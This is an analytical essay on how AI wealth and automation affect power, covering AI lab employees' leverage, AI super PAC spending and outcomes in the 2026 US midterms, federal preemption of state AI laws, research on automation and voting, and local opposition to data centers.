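Employees' financial stake may have been one reason. According to press reports at the time, they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and a collapse of the company would have ended the deal. Equity can also discourage criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

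Wealth makes it easier for employees to leave an AI company. An engineer with $10 million in the bank can resign over a dangerous product, while one with a mortgage and no savings may keep quiet. But wealth gives employees less independence while it is still tied to the company. If a delayed release cuts the share price by 20 percent, an employee with $10 million in company stock loses $2 million. Employees who have already sold their shares don't face this loss. Anthropic's listing will eventually let more of its employees sell, which should make them more independent, but until they do, they have an unusually strong interest in a high share price.

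Staff have sometimes opposed profitable work. In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the US military. In response, Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew that promise in 2025.

The 2026 resignations were individual acts, and it is hard to find a decision they changed. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Public attention to AI risk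 grew sharply after Coxon left, which may affect regulators more than it affects either company.

On October 8, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading companies. The companies would have to respond if hundreds left together, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, but they can replace people who leave one at a time, and the remaining staff will on average be less worried. People who stay can at least object before a release. In November, Axios reported that many employees at both companies doubted that their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies acknowledged that they might slow down, though neither attributed this to its staff.

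### What if AI does the research?

Staff have this power only while the company needs them. Anthropic published an estimate in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. In its October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September.

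Suppose a company has 100 research projects and half of its researchers walk out. If people lead all the projects, 50 stop. If AI leads some of them and the remaining staff can supervise those, the number that stop falls to 37 when AI leads 26 and to 10 when it leads 80. As AI leads more projects, a walkout disrupts less of the company's research, so management has less reason to give in.

AI is not yet close to replacing the best researchers. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that two leading models had tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Google DeepMind reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of its code changes. For now, AI may even increase the leverage of the few people who can direct it well, since each is responsible for more of the company's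 output. Junior engineers whose main skill is writing code have already lost much of their leverage.

According to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic plans to have AI improve itself and expects to lose to competitors if the plan fails. If the plan succeeds, the company would depend less on its researchers and more on computing power, which would give its suppliers more influence. Fewer employees would also know what the company is building and be able to warn outsiders.

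## Does AI money buy influence over AI rules?

Governments can overrule an AI company's founders, directors and staff, so people who earn money from AI have a reason to spend some of it on politics. Bell and Korinek worry that this could become part of a feedback loop. In this loop, AI makes incomes more unequal, which gives rich people more political influence and leaves many others discontented and open to populism. Democratic institutions then weaken and redistribute less, which increases inequality further. Sudden job losses could speed this up and leave a country with much larger income gaps and little say for ordinary citizens.

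Such a loop can level off or keep growing, and nobody knows which it would do in the case of AI. Suppose AI raises the Gini coefficient by 2 points, and each rise weakens redistribution enough to cause another rise half as large. The rises (2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on) add up to 4 points. If each rise were instead larger than the last, inequality would keep growing until something outside the loop stopped it.

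The two forces that start the loop can also oppose each other, because rich donors may want fewer AI rules while discontented voters want more.

### Do the rich usually get their way?

The best-known test of elite influence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about possible changes in national policy. For each change, they estimated support among people with median incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, recorded which powerful interest groups were for or against it, and checked whether the government made it within four years.

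In a statistical model that included middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups, middle-income people's views had almost no connection with whether the government adopted a policy change. Their coefficient was 0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. The government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that a fifth of affluent people supported, and 45 percent of those that four-fifths supported.

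J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the same questions in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of rich and middle-income people wanted the same thing about 90 percent of the time. In the other 185 cases, the rich got their way 98 times (53 percent) and the middle 87 times (47 percent). Omar Bashir's simulations in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) suggested that Gilens and Page's method could badly underestimate the influence of middle-income people.

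Many of the 185 disagreements were small, so the near-tie is weaker evidence of equal influence than it seems. In an earlier book, *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens found that when the two groups' support differed by at least 10 percentage points, policy followed the affluent but not middle-income people. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell later compared European countries in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* and found that the rich had slightly more influence. Affluent people probably do have extra influence, but they seldom need it, because they usually want the same policies as most people.

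None of this research is about people like the AI donors. A household at the 90th income percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, so Gilens and Page's affluent Americans include many of the lawyers and managers whose salaries AI may reduce. Their results for interest groups are more relevant. The study measured how much influence people had, but not whether that influence grows with inequality, as Bell and Korinek's loop requires.

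Experiments can show more directly what money buys. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When an office learned that the visitors were campaign donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available. Such access may be worth paying for even if it rarely changes the outcome of a vote. In a study of energy companies, Karam Kang (2016) estimated that lobbying barely changed a policy's chance of passing but still returned more than 130 percent on average, because the policies were worth so much. For example, if a bill is worth $2 billion to a company, raising its chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $2 million on average, so the company would have good reason to spend $1 million to do it.

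### Who paid in 2026

The US midterm elections were the first in which AI money played a large part. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates directly. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*), about as much as Anthropic takes in as revenue every ten hours.

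The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. The venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. One of its committees supports Democrats and another Republicans. By April 2026, the network and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million in donations, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

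Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also has a committee for each party. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself has given millions to an affiliated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go toward elections. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists $20 million from Anthropic and $30 million from undisclosed donors at the same nonprofit. The condition may not matter much, because if Anthropic's gift pays for research and general advertising, the nonprofit can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Critics also suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its business, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*.

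Meta has its own committees, which focus mostly on state politics. The same tracker lists $45 million for a national committee and $20 million for one in California, and lists both as dormant. All of the $1.9 million it lists as Meta's spending came from two smaller committees, for Texas and Illinois.

The public totals leave out a lot of spending. According to NOTUS, nonprofits can run advertisements that praise or criticize a candidate without naming their donors, provided they avoid phrases such as "vote for". Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The totals also exclude lobbying. The number of organizations lobbying Congress on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 462 in 2024, Tech Policy Press reported.

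### The most expensive primary

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, cowrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI models. When he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, Leading the Future made him its first target. According to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Bores wasn't close to being the frontrunner at the time, and the attack boosted his campaign.

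Leading the Future eventually spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. With other groups' money, outside spending passed $40 million, the most in any House primary of the cycle.

Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Leading the Future could say that it had kept Bores out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he pledged to pursue the same AI rules as Bores, Fortune (2026) reported. Nathan Calvin, quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), said the backlash had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of a seat. Public First's $15 million explains the close result at least as well. A single race isn't enough to separate the two effects, because Public First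 spent its money in response to Leading the Future's smaller sum.

After the primary, the industry became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

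### How to win 90 percent of the time

In most of the close races where the AI networks spent money, the side they backed lost on November 3. The table combines races described by Sataua and by White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Some of the spending was in primaries.

| Race | Network and spending | Its candidate | Result for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied group, $4.8 million | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
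| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future, $260,000 | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Florida, 25th district | Public First, $857,000 | Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
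| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $274,000 | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 | Opposed Gabe Evans (R) | Won |

Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though it also backed losers. A simpler explanation for the table is that Democrats did very well everywhere. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they took both the House and the Senate. The Republican lost every race in the table except Nebraska's, whichever AI network was involved. These results are equally weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money and that the money was useless, since Graham might have lost by more without it.

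Political groups can report high win rates even after a bad election. Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist. Fairshake's spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted slightly differently and found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

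A group with no effect on elections that backed the same 74 favorites as Fairshake and chose sides in the other 18 races by coin toss would expect to win 83 of 92, or 90 percent. Almost all of Fairshake's record therefore comes from its choice of races. The record looks weaker when weighted by money, since about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

According to White, AI super PACs were also undefeated in races their candidates were always going to win. White's *Election results* shows the same effect in primaries for crypto and AI groups combined. They got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats (91 percent), but only 72 percent of their primary money went to the winning side.

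Donors may still back a certain winner to gain access or to reward a loyal member of Congress. A high win rate also makes a group's threat to oppose a politician more frightening, so the politician may change position before the group has spent anything. This kind of influence should show up in legislation rather than in election results, and the industry's main legislative goal is specific enough to track.

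### The campaign against state AI laws

Congress has passed no general AI law, so most binding AI rules in the United States come from states. AI companies have therefore sought preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws on a subject. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked nearly all state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Leading the Future's money cannot explain the House vote, because its founders started it a few weeks after the Senate vote.

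In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, and President Trump publicly supported the idea (Alvarez, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, 2025). That effort also failed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then wrote a narrower draft in June 2026 that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours (DLA Piper, *US Federal*).

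In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, among other things. It would also stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

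Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that Trahan proposed "floor preemption" on November 19, after the election. Suppose federal law gives a company 15 days to report a serious incident, one state gives it 3 days, and another has no rule. Under a federal floor, the company would have 3 days in the first state and 15 in the second. Under a federal ceiling, which is how critics read the June draft, it would have 15 days in both.

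| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Budget bill | Blocks nearly all for ten years | Senate removed it |
| November 2025 | Addition to the defense bill | Overrides them | Congress left it out |
| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Blocks laws on AI development for three years | Sponsors moved to a narrower bill |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Blocks new duties for developers in three areas | Not passed |
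| November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Overrides only weaker laws | Goes to the new Congress |

Each version of the proposal since 2025 has asked for less. If money were buying this policy in Congress, the proposals should have become more favorable to Leading the Future as it spent more. Later versions may favor the industry more. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that strict regulation would have to survive a presidential veto, which gives the industry's allies a strong position in any negotiation.

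The industry has done better with the executive branch. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law. Courts had not settled the question by late November.

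Donations may have influenced Trump's AI policy. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. But Trump had favored light regulation of AI since returning to office, before that gift, and saw AI investment as central to economic growth and competition with China. The gift could just as easily have rewarded his policy as influenced it.

The industry's clearest success is in Colorado. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mostly on notices to the public. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but Polis already had doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the state might have weakened it anyway.

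Other states kept pursuing AI rules. Illinois lawmakers passed a bill on transparency for the largest AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In Utah, the White House pressed Republican legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. He defied the administration for months and later won a state Senate race. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June 2026, states were regulating AI more than when Trump warned them not to.

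### Did the money work, cancel out or backfire?

The strongest case that AI money buys policy is that Congress has not heavily regulated AI. Leading the Future's donors wanted this, but they also wanted Congress to override state AI laws, which it has not done. Congress passes few major laws on any subject. In Gilens and Page's data, even changes that four-fifths of affluent people supported failed more often than they succeeded. This bias toward inaction can explain both outcomes without any donations.

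The race in New York fits the idea that opposing donations cancel out. The two networks spent heavily against each other there, and the winner held much the same views on AI as the loser. The networks rarely competed directly elsewhere. Florida's 25th district was an odd exception because Leading the Future supported the Democrat and the network that wants stronger rules supported the Republican.

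Even if the two networks' spending canceled out perfectly, the owners of AI would still have a lot of influence. Both networks depend on people who made money from AI or invested in it, and their dispute is largely about how strictly the government should regulate companies like theirs. People without that kind of money have a much smaller part in the argument. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 opposing Buckhout in North Carolina, less than a tenth of what Leading the Future spent against Bores. If the two networks agreed on something, such as opposing a tax on AI profits, their money would add up instead of canceling out.

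There is also some evidence that the spending provoked voters. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and used the industry's support against her. Bores thought the attacks on him had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the crypto industry's methods do not work for AI. One likely reason is that few voters have strong views on cryptocurrency, while many worry about AI. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

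The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that businesses usually win on issues that voters ignore and lose much of their advantage once voters pay attention, which helps reconcile these results. An $8 million advertising campaign tends to draw attention to an issue. Lawsuits, agency statements and the exact wording of a preemption clause attract far less attention, and the industry's gains so far have come mostly through the first two. On this evidence, AI money probably buys access and some influence over details, but it did not buy control of the 2026 elections or a federal ban on state rules.

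It is harder to connect any of this to a change in the distribution of income. Andreessen and Horowitz were rich before ChatGPT, while Amodei's and Brockman's fortunes come largely from AI, so AI has created some new donors on both sides. But Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent, and its backers could easily have given more. What held them back in 2026 seems to have been fear of the voters, which a larger capital share would not have removed, even though it would have made them richer.

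## How do gains and losses from AI change what people vote for?

Fear of voters restrains AI donors only if voters want something the donors don't, and care enough about it to change their votes. AI's effect on people's incomes could affect both. Someone who expects a raise from AI has little reason to want it slowed down. Someone who loses a job to AI might vote for stricter AI rules. But they might instead vote for higher unemployment benefits or for a party that blames immigrants, neither of which would give them more control over how companies develop AI.

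### Robots and the radical right

Industrial robots have been replacing factory workers for decades, so researchers know more about their political effects than about AI's. In *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They could not rely on people's current jobs. A man who lost his place in a car plant to a robot and became a security guard would seem safe from robots, although they had already cost him his job. They therefore estimated which occupations each person would probably have held before robots spread, given characteristics such as age, sex and education, and calculated

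exposure = (sum over occupations of p × a) × R

Here *p* is the probability that the person would have worked in an occupation, *a* is how easily machines can do that occupation's work, and *R* is how fast the country was adopting robots. Suppose a man without a degree would have had a 50 percent chance of factory work, with an *a* of 0.8, and a 50 percent chance of other work, with an *a* of 0.2. The sum of *p* × *a* is 0.5. For a graduate with a 10 percent chance of factory work and a 90 percent chance of the other work, it is 0.26. Both people's exposure would be twice as high in a country that adopted robots twice as fast.

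People more exposed to robots were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, traditional cultural views and globalization. Comparing regions would have hidden much of this pattern, because robots helped some people and hurt others in the same place.

Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared local labor markets in the United States in *Political Machinery* (2018). They found that Donald Trump did better in 2016 where exposure to robots was higher, even after accounting for trade, offshoring and other explanations. They calculated that if exposure had not grown in the years just before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency.

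Even a small effect could have changed the result in those states, because Trump won each by less than one percentage point. If one in 100 of his voters there had switched to Clinton, she would have won all three. The calculation about Chinese imports changes the result in the same three states. Both calculations could be right, because in such a close election many small influences were each enough to decide the outcome.

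The voters harmed by robots do not seem to have demanded fewer of them. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar et al., 2025) reviews research showing that workers tend to blame trade and immigration, rather than automation, for their economic insecurity. Trump promised to act on both trade and immigration, and companies remained free to install robots without limits.

### Many exposed workers expect to gain from AI

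AI could have a different effect, because many people whose jobs it can partly do expect it to make them more productive and better paid. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Lall, 2026) found that workers in western Europe in occupations with high AI exposure were less favorable to redistribution, less likely to support the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. A consultant who expects AI to raise her pay and not take her job would expect to pay more for redistribution and be less likely to need it.

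Occupations differ in many ways besides AI exposure, which makes links between exposure and voting hard to interpret. In the United States, more exposed workers lean toward the Democrats. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that 27.8 percent of Democrats and 22.5 percent of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025. The gap disappeared once they accounted for education, industry and occupation. Democrats use AI more because of the jobs they have, and those jobs may have shaped their politics long before AI arrived.

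*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) avoids this problem with an experiment. In July 2023, the researchers gave three office tasks to 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complex passage. The researchers encouraged about half of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

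People in the ChatGPT group were no more afraid of losing their jobs. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think that AI would benefit them or had more benefits than drawbacks, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. Yet they described themselves as more left-wing and were more supportive of government training programs. Weaker evidence suggests that they also favored government help for the unemployed.

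Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who expected to do well themselves had begun to worry about others. Before the experiment, they had instead registered predictions that using AI would make people fear for their own jobs and see AI more negatively. Participants also answered the questions about government help before placing themselves on a left–right scale, so some may have described themselves as left-wing to match their earlier answers. The participants used the 2023 version of ChatGPT for only half an hour, which is a poor substitute for years of working with today's systems.

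Antoniades and colleagues compared actual votes in US counties with growth in demand for AI skills. For each county, they measured how much the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills had grown in each occupation, then weighted the occupations by their share of the county's employment in 2009. One standard deviation more growth, equivalent to about one more AI job in every 1,000 advertised, was associated with a gain for the Democrats of 3.4 percentage points in the 2024 presidential election, relative to 2020. The gain was about 5 points in Republican-leaning counties and 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

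Their explanation is that moderate voters rewarded the party in the White House for a stronger local economy, and that the new jobs attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic. Since the Democrats' national vote share fell by about three points between the two elections, "gain" here mostly means a smaller loss.

The estimate seems too large to accept without question. One advertisement in 1,000 is a tiny part of a local economy, yet the estimated effect is bigger than the national swing. Antoniades and colleagues accounted for robots, imports and the pandemic, but they measured the growth in AI hiring within each county, whereas the China Shock studies used national import growth so that local events could not distort the measure. A county that was becoming more attractive to young graduates for other reasons could have gained both AI jobs and Democratic votes.

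### Can these results be reconciled?

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because the researchers studied different experiences:

| Study | What differed between people or places | Effect on income | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anelli, Colantone and Stanig | Vulnerability to robots | Likely loss | More support for the radical right |
| Frey, Berger and Chen | Local exposure to robots | Likely loss | More votes for Trump |
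| Lall | AI exposure of the person's occupation | Expected gain | Less support for redistribution, more for the mainstream right |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Use of ChatGPT on three tasks | Expected gain | Further left, less support for limits on AI |
| Antoniades and colleagues | Local growth in AI job advertisements | Actual gain | More votes for the Democrats |

People who lose from a technology may turn against established parties, while people who gain have more reason to support them. This would explain the two robot studies, Lall's findings and some of the Democrats' gains in 2024, when they held the presidency. If Democrats gained because voters were rewarding the party in office, AI hiring should help Republicans while Trump is president. If Democrats gained because graduates moved in, AI hiring should keep helping them.

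The western European and British results are harder to reconcile, because people in both cases expected to gain, but their views on government help moved in opposite directions. This may be because the British participants had just watched a machine do office work and were thinking about what it might do to other people. That concern might fade as AI becomes ordinary.

None of the three AI studies looks separately at people who have lost work or pay because of AI. Such people may be hard to identify. So far, AI seems to have affected jobs mainly by reducing the hiring of beginners, and an applicant who never gets an interview usually can't tell whether the reason was AI, interest rates or a stronger candidate.

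### Income support or a say over AI?

Voters may want the government to provide income, for example through higher unemployment benefits, or to control AI, for example by licensing models or slowing their adoption. Some policies do both, such as a tax on automation that raises money and discourages companies from replacing workers. But support for the two can change separately. In the British experiment, using ChatGPT increased support for government help but reduced support for limits on AI.

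Evidence from workers who see a threat to their own jobs points the other way. Anelli and colleagues later showed people videos of a language model doing the most common core task in their occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that this changed their support for automation taxes and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. In Spain, Aina Gallego and colleagues found that information about the risks of new technology increased support for slowing it down, but not for compensating those who lose.

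In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States. Some read an invented political statement that promised to promote AI and automation, to protect workers from them, or to do both. Among those who read no statement, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The promise to protect workers, which also warned of job losses, raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while the promise to promote the technology lowered it by 2.6 points.

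The statements had much less effect on which policy people wanted. Reading any of them slightly increased support for restrictions on big technology companies, for redistribution and for education. People may want the government to do something about AI without having decided which of these policies they prefer.

About 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did so when given a link. More than half of those who signed chose the petition that combined promoting AI with protecting workers. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign any petition.

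Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties in Europe and the United States had said so little about AI. Parties look for issues that bring out their supporters and divide those supporters from opponents, and these statements did neither. Politicians may also find it risky to commit to a position while nobody knows who will lose from AI. A separate study they review found that AI and automation do less than offshoring to increase support for candidates who promise to protect workers.

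Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned a Cornell University experiment that could show more clearly which policies people want. They would show 1,500 participants videos about technology that either replaces workers or helps them, then measure support for redistribution, AI regulation and taxes on capital separately.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

American voters are worried about AI and jobs, and most want more regulation. In April, the survey company Verasight published *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?*, based on a survey of 2,840 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reported a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. The New Republic described a poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters, commissioned by the progressive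 advocacy group Working Families Power.

| Poll | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Will AI increase unemployment? | 78% agree, 35% strongly |
| Verasight | How much should the government regulate AI? | Significantly 57%, somewhat 34%, minimally 9% |
| Change Research | Stricter AI rules, even if China might take the lead? | Most choose stricter rules |
| Working Families Power | Are you concerned that AI will cause US job losses? | 73% yes |
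| Working Families Power | Could AI affect your job, your household's income or the jobs of people close to you? | 62% worried |
| Working Families Power | Should the government support retraining for people who lose jobs to AI? | At least 80% yes |

Some of these questions encourage agreement. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads out, and a question about retraining that does not mention the cost will get a lot of support. Working Families Power also asked whether AI should "work for working people, not just make billionaires richer", and surprisingly, only 73 percent agreed.

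The Change Research question is more informative because it included a drawback of stricter rules, losing a lead over China, although that is less personal than paying higher prices. More Republicans chose stricter rules than opposed them, even though their party's leaders warned against regulation.

The public broadly supports regulating AI but is divided over who should be in charge. When Verasight asked who should be mainly responsible for AI safety, 43 percent named the companies that develop it, 28 percent the government and 26 percent an independent body. Since 91 percent wanted at least some regulation, at least a third of all respondents must have wanted regulation while holding the companies mainly responsible. Primary voters, who choose the parties' candidates, wanted regulation most, with 71 percent favoring significant regulation. They were also less inclined to leave safety to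 the companies.

In the Working Families Power poll, large majorities supported both kinds of policy. They wanted retraining and a share of AI's gains through higher pay or shorter work weeks, and they wanted employers to give notice before replacing jobs with AI. The group complained that neither party was responding, but by August both parties were campaigning on a different AI issue.

### Data centers on the ballot

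That issue was data centers. A March Gallup poll found that 71 percent of Americans opposed building them locally, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both parties were running television advertisements about them in the races for governor in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Florida.

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers. Lundry (2026) found in *Data Center Doldrums* that the side favoring restrictions won 46 of them, typically with about 77 percent of the vote. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn the city council's rezoning of land for data centers, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

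These measures tend to reach the ballot where residents are already angry, so the margins probably overstate national opposition slightly. In CBS News exit polls, 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans.

It is less clear how many people changed their vote because of the issue. Lundry reports that 56 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centers had played a major or crucial part in how they voted for Congress. The day after the vote, the libertarian magazine Reason ran the headline *It was a data center election after all*. But in the same poll, 89 percent called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, and 90 percent said the same about government corruption. In an October survey paid for by OpenAI, only 3 percent named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, ranking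 them 14th of 15 issues.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, but the same survey included a useful experiment on wording. Half the respondents were asked directly how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent of them answered "a lot" or "some". The other half could first say that these positions had no influence at all, and only 33 percent of them gave one of those two answers. The 56 percent in NBC's poll may be too high for the same reason.

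CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that opposition to data centers had benefited Democrats, because most opponents voted for them. But most opponents would have voted Democratic even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. In a town with 40 Democrats and 40 Republicans, about 35 of the Democrats and 25 of the Republicans would oppose data centers, based on CBS's percentages. If everyone voted for their usual party, 58 percent of the opponents would vote Democratic.

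Opposition to data centers has changed what politicians promise. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all included a hard line on data centers in their platforms. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year halt to construction. According to MPR News (2026), other Republicans also turned against data centers because so many of their own voters opposed them, while Trump kept urging states to build more. Members of Congress responded similarly to Chinese imports, changing their positions on trade before voters had replaced them.

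Wages do not seem to be the main reason for this opposition. In the OpenAI-funded survey, 23 percent named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers and 15 percent named harms from AI. Opposition to data centers is therefore weak evidence that AI's effects on pay are changing votes, though it shows that voters will act against AI companies when they expect a cost they can recognize. More respondents said their vote was affected by politicians not listening (28 percent) than by the data centers themselves (23 percent), which suggests that some voters want a say in addition to lower bills.

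A local vote can keep a data center out of one town, but the company can build in another, and the vote has no effect on which models it trains there. Statewide limits would be harder to avoid. Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas, promised to halt new data center approvals. If several large states did this, AI companies would have to pay more for computing power or wait longer for it, so voters worried about their electricity bills would have slowed AI development for everyone.

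## Do workers lose bargaining power when AI can replace them?

Workers influence companies and governments partly because both lose something when people refuse to work, fight or pay taxes. If AI can do the work instead, a refusal harms them less. Someone who has lost a job can still vote against a data center but can no longer go on strike. Some writers on AI think ordinary people would lose political power as well as wages if this happened. Their argument resembles an older theory about why ruling elites shared power.

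### Why did elites give people the vote?

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that fear of revolution was the main reason several European countries gave poorer people the vote. When the British prime minister Earl Grey proposed in 1831 to let more men vote, he told Parliament that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was, and that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In 1866, crowds rioted in London's Hyde Park. The next year, Parliament made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency.

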